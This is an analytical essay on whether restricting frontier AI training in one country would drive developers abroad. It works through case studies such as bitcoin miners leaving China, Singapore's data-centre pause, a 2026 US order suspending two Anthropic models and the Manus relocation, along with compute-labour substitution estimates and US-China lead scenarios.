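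The zero for China is also wrong. In September, the month of the blanket ban, China's hash rate reappeared at 30.47 EH/s, which the Cambridge researchers took as a sign of "significant underground mining activity", according to Forkast. That hash rate would have taken about 320,000 of the best machines then on sale, too many to install in a few weeks. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* gives the likelier explanation, that miners had kept running and hidden behind overseas proxy servers until they thought it safe to stop hiding.

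If those 30 EH/s ran in secret all summer, the hash rate outside China was about 91 EH/s in August, against 86 before the ban, so very few Chinese machines may have been running abroad two months into the crackdown. By January the rate outside China had risen by 62 EH/s from its pre-ban level, to 148, while China's own rate was 34 below its old level. Unless miners were also installing new machines in China, at most 34 of the 62 came from machines that had left the country, and at least 28 came from new ones.

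Seven months after the ban, a little over half of China's mining capacity was still in China, and the rest had moved abroad or stopped. World capacity was already higher than before the ban, and the US had gained the most. Miners also moved to neighbouring Kazakhstan at first, but its grid ran short of power and the operator cut them off in January 2022. Covert mining in China has since grown. Bitcoin News cites an estimate by Luxor, a mining services firm, that China had 145 EH/s four years after the ban, or 14% of the world total. That is about twice China's capacity before the ban, though it may take fewer machines because newer ones are much faster.

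Mining machines are far easier to move than AI clusters. A leading model from 2020 weighed about 15 kilograms and drew a little over 3 kilowatts, so a miner could load a few hundred into a lorry and plug them in wherever there was cheap electricity and a basic building. Each machine works independently and exchanges little data with its pool, so a poor connection does little harm, and a site can start earning money as soon as its first machine is running. A rack of AI chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes, usually needs liquid cooling, and is of little use for frontier training until thousands of other racks are running too. Miners also faced no export controls on their machines. An AI developer would therefore be unlikely to relocate its hardware faster than miners did.

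A frontier cluster would also be harder to hide than the covert Chinese miners of September 2021, who were using roughly a gigawatt spread across many small sites. A cluster drawing that much power sits on one campus or a few, where the power company would almost certainly notice it.

### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 but left existing ones alone. It did not pass a law or announce the change. Operators worked it out when they could no longer get permits, according to BeBeez, and the government acknowledged the pause only in late 2020, in a short statement from several agencies. The government was concerned about the electricity and water that data centres use. Rajah & Tann (2022), a law firm, also links the pause to Singapore's commitments on greenhouse gases.

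No data centre is known to have left Singapore, which had more than 70 in 2021, with a capacity of about 1,000 megawatts. Projects approved earlier continued to open. JLL, a property consultancy, lists three that opened in 2021 and a third Google site that opened in August 2022. The next round of building went elsewhere, much of it to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait.

Johor's data-centre growth began some time after Singapore's pause, perhaps partly because Singapore introduced the pause so quietly. DC Byte (2024), which tracks the data-centre market, put the state's total at more than 1,500 megawatts in February 2024 and found that most of the growth had come in the previous three years, so from about 2021. That total includes projects that companies had only committed to or begun to plan, so the capacity in operation was much smaller.

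Growth has continued since. In October 2026 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that the operator DayOne had doubled its financing for Johor to 30 billion ringgit (roughly $7 billion) as the capacity it bills for passed 1 gigawatt. Some of that capacity may be elsewhere, but if most of it is in Johor, DayOne alone now bills for about as much there as all of Singapore had in 2021.

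Singapore added 768 megawatts between 2015 and 2020, or roughly 150 a year, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. At that pace it would have added about 675 megawatts between mid-2019 and February 2024. Even if all of that had gone to Johor, the pause would account for less than half of the 1,500 megawatts there. This crude estimate could be too low, because demand for data centres was accelerating and Singapore might have built faster than before. It could also be too high, because Singapore did not stop building entirely.

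Johor also offered abundant land, cheaper power and overland cable links to Singapore, according to Rajah & Tann (2024). Singapore is short of land and power, so some construction would probably have moved to Johor even without the pause. The pause likely made this happen sooner and led operators to consider a place they had previously ignored.

Lifting the restriction did not bring construction back. Singapore ended the pause in 2022 but limited new data centres to 60 megawatts a year, according to MetProperty's *Johor Emerges as Data Centre Hotspot as Singapore Hits Capacity Wall*. In May 2024 it announced at least 300 megawatts of additional capacity, according to the law firm Linklaters. By then Johor had campuses under way that would each exceed 100 megawatts.

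Singapore's pause was closer to the construction halt that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have proposed for the US than to a ban on training, because a construction halt leaves existing clusters running and pushes new ones abroad. Companies building training clusters would have a wider choice of destinations than Singapore's operators had, since many of those operators' customers wanted data centres close by, and training doesn't need to be near customers.

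But Johor took about five years to attract perhaps one or two gigawatts of data centres, and one frontier developer may be using five gigawatts by the end of 2026. Singapore also never tried to stop companies from building in Malaysia. Its concern was its own grid, and building in Johor solved that problem. An American government that restricted training because it thought the models dangerous would have good reason to object to the same models being trained in another country.

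### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US government to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the suspension covered all users, although some press reports said that only users outside the US lost access.

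The government has never published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government acted because officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said a demonstration it reviewed exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It complied but objected to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent process.

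The European Union first responded by asking for equal treatment. On 14 June the European Commission said that US controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). A day later Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026).

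Austria went further in a letter to Virkkunen from Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalisation, which Bloomberg reported on 28 June. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his proposal that member states explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". Pröll offered legal certainty, market access, capital and compatible values, and conceded that people would doubt the proposal was feasible.

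By then the dispute was nearly over. Around 27 June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. Fortune reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had praised "significant progress" in a letter. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look proactively for security risks, deal with them and cooperate with the government.

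Nothing left the US in those 18 days, and there are good reasons to doubt that a longer order would have changed that. Europe still lacked comparable clusters and capital, as Leicht had objected earlier in the year. Mistral's site in France has about 3% of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and the American owners of Anthropic's chips would have needed US permission to ship them to Austria.

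The order itself would have been another obstacle, because it prohibited Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, such as Austrian engineers in Vienna, access to Fable 5. Anthropic would have had to break American law to use the two models in Europe, or else train replacements from scratch.

The episode is a weak test of relocation, however, because **the order limited access to two finished models but did not limit training**. Anthropic could still use its clusters and sell its older models. It had little reason to consider an expensive move over a dispute that it described as a misunderstanding. The order came closest to affecting development through staff, since a good part of the American research workforce comes from abroad. A long ban on foreign employees' use of the newest models would have made their jobs harder, and some might have gone to work in other countries.

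Washington can act quickly. Anthropic had to take two models offline within hours of getting a letter. A developer trying to escape an American rule by building a cluster in the Gulf would need years, and Washington could step in at any point.

### Manus and the move to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as web research and report writing with little supervision. Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, released it in March 2025. That July the company moved its head office to Singapore. It laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), and moved part of the team. The move took a few months, and the Chinese government did not visibly try to stop it.

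No single rule had prompted Manus's departure. A Chinese company with American customers and investors faces pressure from both governments, and the US Treasury had already opened an inquiry into an investment in Manus by the American venture firm Benchmark. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), an analysis by a Beijing lawyer, describes the move as common among Chinese start-ups that want foreign capital and looser rules on data and exports.

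Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Chinese officials responded in March 2026 by summoning the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barring them from leaving the country, as Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters. Their former employees continued working at Meta's office in Singapore.

On 27 April China's main economic planning agency prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to undo it, in an announcement one line long (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). The buyer was American and Manus was a Singaporean company, but Zhou explains that Chinese regulators look at the substance of a business rather than where its holding company is registered. In their view Manus was still Chinese because its technology, founders, engineers and early data came from China.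 He thinks this is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in AI under China's current review rules, which took effect in 2021.

Meta gave in, even though the purchase seems to have closed already. It also had revenue to protect, because Chinese advertisers bring it billions of dollars a year. In August Manus told users that it would become independent again and delete some of the data created since the acquisition. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026), a report in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, says that Tencent, Sequoia China and other investors raised money to buy the shares back from Meta and then helped arrange a new round of more than $500 million. The round valued the company at $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. Chinese investors now own most of it.

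The government lifted the founders' travel bans, and Xiao has since travelled between China and Singapore. In October Manus advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing. But the company did not move back entirely. Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reported on 3 December that it still runs its overseas business from Singapore, where it has just over 100 staff, while developing a product for the Chinese market.

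Manus's office and much of its staff stayed abroad, while ownership returned to China and new hiring shifted there. Manus did leave China, and Beijing objected to who bought it. Duncan Clark, a consultant who advised Alibaba in its early days, therefore overstated the lesson when he concluded that founders would learn that "if you start in China, you stay in China", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*.

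Manus was also much easier to move than a frontier developer because it doesn't train frontier models. Ji has said it runs on outside models such as Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, according to DoNews' *重启人生的Manus，能重启AI出海的游戏规则吗？* (2026). It therefore needed no cluster and could serve customers from anywhere.

The Manus case shows that a government can still reach a company after it has moved, mostly through its people. Beijing had power over the founders because they returned for the meetings, and they had reasons to return, whether family, investors or future business in China. The staff of an American developer that moved to Abu Dhabi would have similar ties to California. The US doesn't have China's system of travel bans, and American courts would probably be slower to let officials confine a company's founders without charge. It could instead use export controls on technology and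 sanctions on companies that deal with the developer.

China has since tightened the rules that Manus got around. New regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026, and by September some AI staff needed approval to travel abroad. A Chinese start-up planning the same move today would probably need Beijing's agreement before leaving.

### Threats to leave the EU and California

Companies have also threatened to leave over AI rules that had not yet passed. In May 2023, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It opened an office in Dublin that year and later in Paris, Brussels and Munich. The Act became law in August 2024, and OpenAI signed its voluntary code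 of practice in 2025.

Altman was threatening to stop selling in Europe, which would not have moved any training. OpenAI had already blocked ChatGPT in one country, Italy, at the end of March 2023, after the privacy regulator there ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. Companies have since held back individual products from Europe for months at a time, and Meta refused to offer some of its models there at all, but none of the leading developers has left the market.

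In 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and accept liability for some disasters. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned in a letter that August that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and several investors predicted the same. Wiener replied that the bill would cover any developer doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving to Texas. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

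Exactly a year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic are still headquartered in San Francisco. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because state officials might block the company's corporate restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave, and the next month it promised the state's attorney general that it would stay, as part of the agreement that let the restructuring proceed.

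None of these companies left, but this is weaker evidence of bluffing than it seems. The EU softened some of its plans for general-purpose models before the Act passed, Newsom vetoed the stricter California bill, and OpenAI was allowed to restructure. The companies may have stayed because their threats worked, or because the rules they ended up with were cheap to follow.

Both laws also apply to companies that sell in the territory, wherever they train their models. A developer could have escaped them only by giving up a large market, and moving its offices alone would not have been enough. A ban only on training inside the US would give companies a stronger reason to leave, because they could train a model in the Emirates and still sell it to Americans, unless Congress banned such sales too.

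## What a restriction in one country would move, and when

A developer that leaves the US can train a frontier model only once its chips, staff, money and know-how are working together in the new place, and these would arrive at very different speeds. What the developer could do with the inputs that arrive first depends on whether it can make up for a shortage of one with more of another.

### Complements and substitutes

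Suppose a research team needs 100 researchers and 100,000 chips. A developer with 300 researchers and 100,000 chips can run only one team, and 200 of its researchers have nothing to do. Economists call such inputs complements, and the scarcest one sets the output:

output = min(300 / 100, 100,000 / 100,000) = min(3, 1) = 1

If researchers and chips can replace each other completely, because thinking harder about which experiments to run does the same job as running more of them, then output is a weighted average of the two. With equal weights, the same developer produces (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, and it could keep producing output with no chips.

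Most real inputs fall somewhere between these extremes. Economists often describe them with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

output = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

K is compute and L is research labour, each measured against a reference team, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how strongly a developer switches between the two when their relative price changes. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a developer with σ = 0.5 uses about 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, and one with σ = 2 uses four times as much.

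A σ near zero gives the first example and a very large σ gives the second. At σ = 0.5, the developer with 300 researchers produces 1.5. The number of chips caps output, however many researchers the developer hires, only when σ is below 1. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 chips, even a million researchers would produce slightly less than 2.

### What Whitfill and Wu found

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ for AI research. They wanted to know whether AI that does its own research could improve explosively without more chips, but σ also matters for relocation. Their data cover 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ from how closely research compute per employee followed the ratio of wages to the price of compute.

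The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is σ = 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies responded by using far more of it per person.

The second estimate uses the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model as the input, instead of raw compute. Each such experiment needs more chips as models grow, so its price rose faster than wages even while compute got cheaper. This version gives σ = −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements.

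The disagreement is therefore about how large researchers' experiments need to be. Cheap compute helps them a great deal if they can learn what they want from small experiments, but if they have to test ideas near full scale, the growing size of models uses up the savings.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both. The second estimate is more vulnerable, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

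In the robustness checks, calculating the price of compute differently lowered the baseline estimate to 0.89, which implies complements rather than substitutes. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49. The near-zero result hardly changed in most of the checks, but all the checks rely on the one-third assumption.

### If the researchers leave and the compute stays

If a group left the US and rented all the idle capacity available outside the US and China, it would have roughly 450,000 H100-equivalents. A leading American developer uses perhaps 5 million, about half of them for research. If the group served no customers, it would have 18% as much research compute as that developer. If a leading developer has about 480 research staff, 300 emigrants would be 63% of a team that size. The table puts both percentages into the CES function with equal weights.

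| Elasticity | Research output with 300 people | With 600 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 18% | 18% |
| 0.89 | 33% | 45% |
| 2.58 | 38% | 62% |

If the second estimate is right, recruiting another 300 people adds nothing until more chips arrive. If the baseline is right, they raise research output by more than half, and a host country could gain a lot by attracting researchers before it has a large cluster. Developers probably spend much more on compute than on salaries, so equal weights overstate what the emigrants could produce. With 80% of the weight on compute, 300 people reach 25% at the higher elasticity.

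The baseline also cannot hold at the extremes. At σ = 2.58, 300 researchers with no chips would do 20% of a leading developer's research, which is implausible. The function also describes only research, the search for better methods. A group that found a better method would still need a cluster to train a model with it.

As AI systems do more AI research, people leaving the country would weaken a restriction less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks that either people or copies of a frontier model perform, and the copies run on chips. A developer with plenty of chips could then make up for missing staff by running more copies, but one with few chips would be short of AI researchers too, however many people it employed.

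### One month, one year, five years

Suppose the US alone bans frontier training on its territory from 1 January 2027. The basic case assumes that the ban does not apply to American companies' clusters abroad, existing export rules stay in force, foreign buyers keep their present share of new chips, and the largest runs still need the largest clusters. The table lists what could be working abroad. Entries marked "est." are estimates, and several are rough.

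| Input | After one month | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A few billion dollars (est.) | $40 billion, enough for a one-gigawatt site (est.) | Depends on access to American customers |
| Researchers | Staff already in foreign offices, perhaps a few hundred (est.) | About 300 more (est.) | 260 more at the ordinary rate of departure, 1,100 at five times that rate (est.) |
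| Know-how | What staff remember | Most of the training software, rewritten (est.) | All of it (est.) |
| Rented chips | Up to 450,000 H100-equivalents, scattered (est.) | About 1 million, over many sites (est.) | Tens of millions on the market, if foreign capacity grows 1.5-fold a year (est.) |
| Chips shipped from the US | None | Up to 1 million, if a hall is empty and both the owner and Washington agree (est.) | Mostly obsolete |
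| New data centres | None | At most the first phase of Stargate UAE (forecast for January 2028) | Up to 11.5 gigawatts, if five announced sites all open (forecast) |
| New chip factories | None | None | Possibly a few, which would still need ASML's machines and high-bandwidth memory (est.) |

The researchers' row uses the retention study's departure rate of 2.3% a year and a workforce of about 2,400 at the American frontier developers.

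After one month the emigrants could do little beyond experiments. After a year they might have about a million H100-equivalents. The largest training runs of January 2027 will probably be about ten times the size of Grok 4's. A run that size would take about three months in practice on a million H100s, if the sites were connected well enough to work together. But it would only match the models American companies already had on the day of the ban. The ban loses its safety benefit when someone abroad goes beyond that level, which takes a bigger run or better methods.

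After five years, several gigawatts of data center capacity could be running in the Gulf, South Korea, India or France, and enough staff could have moved to use it. Their work would then depend mainly on whether American suppliers still sold them chips, which the US government can influence.

### Three assumptions that change the picture

The effect of a US ban would depend first on whether it covered American companies and chips abroad. If it covered American-owned data centres abroad, the chips for rent outside the US and China would fall from about 4.5 million H100-equivalents to 2 million. If it also covered American-designed chips, almost nothing would remain, because American companies design nearly all the AI chips now in data centres, as Bresnick points out. Huawei could not fill the gap, because Chinese companies already want more chips than it can make. McGuire calculated that even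 on aggressive assumptions, Huawei would produce only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027.

Washington took a step in this direction in November 2026, with the rule on Chinese developers' use of American chips outside China. But its record of keeping chips out of China is poor. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel, Sherman and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up there. At the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, that is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than the emigrants would need for a large run. However, smugglers supplied many buyers over several years, while a frontier developer needs all its chips in one place at the same time. It would also have to hide a gigawatt campus in a country that may want good relations with Washington.

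Scarce chips might also go to foreign buyers instead of American ones. The five American frontier developers used about 38% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and roughly half of that, or 19% of the world total, went to research. Suppose they would otherwise buy the same share of new chips for research in 2027, and all of those chips go abroad instead. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold that year, about 16 million H100-equivalents would go abroad, doubling what countries outside the US and China would otherwise receive.

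At a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, those chips would need about 16 gigawatts, more than the five large foreign sites in the table are due to provide by 2031. Newer chips use less power for the same computation, but the wait for electricity would still delay most of the gain for a few years.

The size of this effect depends on how the US writes its rule. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers disclose how they use their compute, that an independent auditor check the disclosures, and that a cap then limit capabilities research. In their illustration, a developer cuts that research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The chips stay in American data centres and keep earning money, so the developer has little reason to cancel its chip orders.

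The third assumption is that dangerous models need the largest clusters. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. If a model took ten times Grok 4's training compute in January 2027, matching it in January 2029 would take only about as much as Grok 4 did, and the 450,000 idle chips could do that in about three weeks. This would have little effect on a restriction meant to keep the US at the frontier, since the best models would still need the most compute. But a restriction meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach would weaken over time, even if nobody left the country.

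### A small country acting alone

If Britain banned frontier training, a developer could leave in weeks. If the share of the world's compute available to rent is the same as at the end of 2025, about 25 million H100-equivalents will be rentable by the end of 2026. A developer using 100,000 H100-equivalents in Britain would need 0.4% of them. A leading American developer that wanted to move everything abroad would need more than all the rentable chips outside the US and China.

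A ban on training in Britain might not force Google DeepMind to move any chips or change its training, because frontier staff in London can work on clusters in the US. If the ban also covered work by people in Britain, Google could transfer them to California. Even if it had to pay the proposed American visa fee of $103,265 for each of 300 people, the fees would total $31 million, less than a thousandth of the price of a one-gigawatt site. Some staff would refuse to go, and losing them might hurt Google more than paying the fees.

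If Britain alone imposed a restriction, it would lose jobs, tax revenue and some influence over the companies, and the rest of the world would go on training much the same models. *America First* (2026), an essay on whether the US could slow AI progress without a treaty, goes further, claiming that only one country can produce a frontier model. Chinese developers are less than a year behind, so this is an overstatement, but it is roughly right about countries with Britain's share of compute.

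The relocation argument is therefore strongest against restrictions in small countries, which a developer can easily leave and which could not have stopped a dangerous model anyway. A British ban would do more good as part of an agreement with the US, because it would remove one place an American developer might move to.

Some small countries control an input that nobody can replace. If the Netherlands stopped exports of ASML's lithography machines, chipmakers everywhere would be short of new ones for years. The Netherlands has little AI compute, but it has more power over what AI models the world can train in the 2030s than any country that only hosts a large cluster.

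### How long a lead would last against a rival that carries on

If a US restriction stopped training there, Chinese developers could continue with the chips and staff they already have. How long the US would stay ahead depends on whether its lead is in models or in compute.

American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones in AI models, according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months. If American developers stopped completely and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese would match the last American models in six to nine months. If half of Chinese progress depends on copying from new American models, catching up would take twice as long.

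The compute lead is longer. If American developers stopped adding compute and the Chinese kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a 10 to 1 gap would close in

ln(10) / ln(2.5) ≈ 2.5 years

At 1.5-fold growth a year, closing the gap would take 5.7 years. The gap would not close this way under a rule that let American companies keep building for their customers, because American compute would keep growing too. Rhodium Group assumes that neither side stops building, and projects that the American total in 2027 will be seven times what Chinese companies can use under loose controls and 12 times under strict ones. In all its projections, the US still has at least three times as much compute in 2030.

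Chinese companies are also spending less. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend an average of about $160 billion each in 2026, nine times as much.

A country can match a rival's best models with far less compute, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out, because even American companies use only a fraction of theirs to train frontier models. China will probably have between 4 and 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. A quarter of that, at one well-connected site, could finish a January 2027 frontier training run in about three months. But China's chips are spread across many companies, and its largest known site is far too small for such a run.

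Developers with less compute can also look for more efficient methods, but Epoch AI explains that these may not help them catch up. If a new method makes everybody's chips three times as productive, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. A method helps developers with less compute catch up only if it helps them much more than those with more compute, as copying from a stronger model does.

### Can the US slow down and stay ahead?

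Hal Brands, writing for AEI in September 2026, argues that the US can restrict frontier AI if it seriously pursues reciprocal restraint from China. Others think the US has some room to act first.

Parrack makes the most detailed case. He points out that American developers already lose time to accidents. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might not be slower overall. He also argues that a lead means little while China can steal model weights or research secrets, and that slower development would give American companies time to improve their security.

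His argument rests mainly on compute. He thinks a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart and does research about 1.9 times as fast because of it, which implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. His figures can be combined with Larsen and Dean's illustration if Chinese laboratories put a similar share of their compute into research. An American developer that cut research from 64% of its compute to a 15% cap would then have about 80% of its Chinese rival's research compute and work about 10% more slowly. It would lose a little over a month of its lead each year, so a lead of six to nine months would last five to eight years.

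That figure depends on China's compute staying spread among several companies, and Parrack raises the objection that China could pool it. He answers that each American laboratory could use a small fraction of its own compute to match a Chinese programme that used half of China's. Epoch AI's figures suggest that OpenAI would have needed about half of its compute to do so at the end of 2025, which is more than a 15% cap would have allowed. Half of China's compute was then about 0.8 to 1 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI used 1.7 million in total.

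In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes measures milder than a halt. Companies would take more time to make models safe, outside evaluators with employee-like access would check that they had, and democratic countries would agree on limits before approaching authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

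Dario Amodei answers the objection about China in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The other ways are mostly tighter chip controls, which would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A six-week delay is small beside a six-month lead, so Anthropic's experience so far is weak evidence of how much harm a year's delay would do.

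Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would cost the US perhaps 1–2%, compared with its tenfold advantage in compute. The estimate is persuasive for rules such as audits, but it doesn't apply to a cap that takes away most of a developer's research compute.

*America First* suggests, as Lifland and colleagues do, that slower American releases would also slow the Chinese developers who train on American models' outputs, even without an agreement. The essay calls this speculation, and nobody has measured how much of Chinese models' ability comes from American models.

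The columnist Marc Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, argues that a lost lead could be permanent. In the nuclear arms race, he says, the US could have built more missiles if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead, but a country with better AI can use it to build better AI still. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who warns that once a country has fallen behind, "it's impossible for you to ever catch up". ChinaTalk's *AI Race* similarly argues that the race has no finishing line and that even a brief gap in ability can have lasting consequences, so the US has to stay ahead throughout.

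Both arguments rest on how strongly AI speeds up AI research, which depends heavily on how easily research labour can substitute for compute, the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. If compute and research labour are complements, the country with ten times as much compute can run experiments that its rival cannot, and a rival with slightly better AI soon runs short of chips. Self-improvement without more chips would then become explosive only if each discovery made the next one easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. In that case, if the US fell behind, it could use its compute to recover. If the two are substitutes, explosive self-improvement without more chips is plausible, and a small lead could grow before the slower country's chips made any difference.

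The estimate near zero supports people who favor slowing down, and the estimate of 2.58 supports Thiessen. If the near-zero estimate is right, relocation would also be slow, because researchers who leave without chips would achieve little. Anyone who thinks a few hundred emigrants could rebuild frontier AI development abroad is assuming something like the higher estimate.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which AI abilities the US has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Graylin, in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, rejects the premise that China would carry on if the US slowed down. He may be right, but the US can find out how Beijing views a pause only by trying one or negotiating.

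The law professor Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects negotiation to fail if the US simply offers to freeze the present order, since China will not agree to stay second. He wants Washington to be ready to threaten China with throttling, and to drop the threat in exchange for a mutual deal on pacing. If the throttling restricted chip supply, the threat would be stronger while China still needs foreign chips, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that SMIC will trail the leading chipmakers through 2027 and 2028. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to make the technology safe, and they want governments to use that time to reach a more durable agreement.
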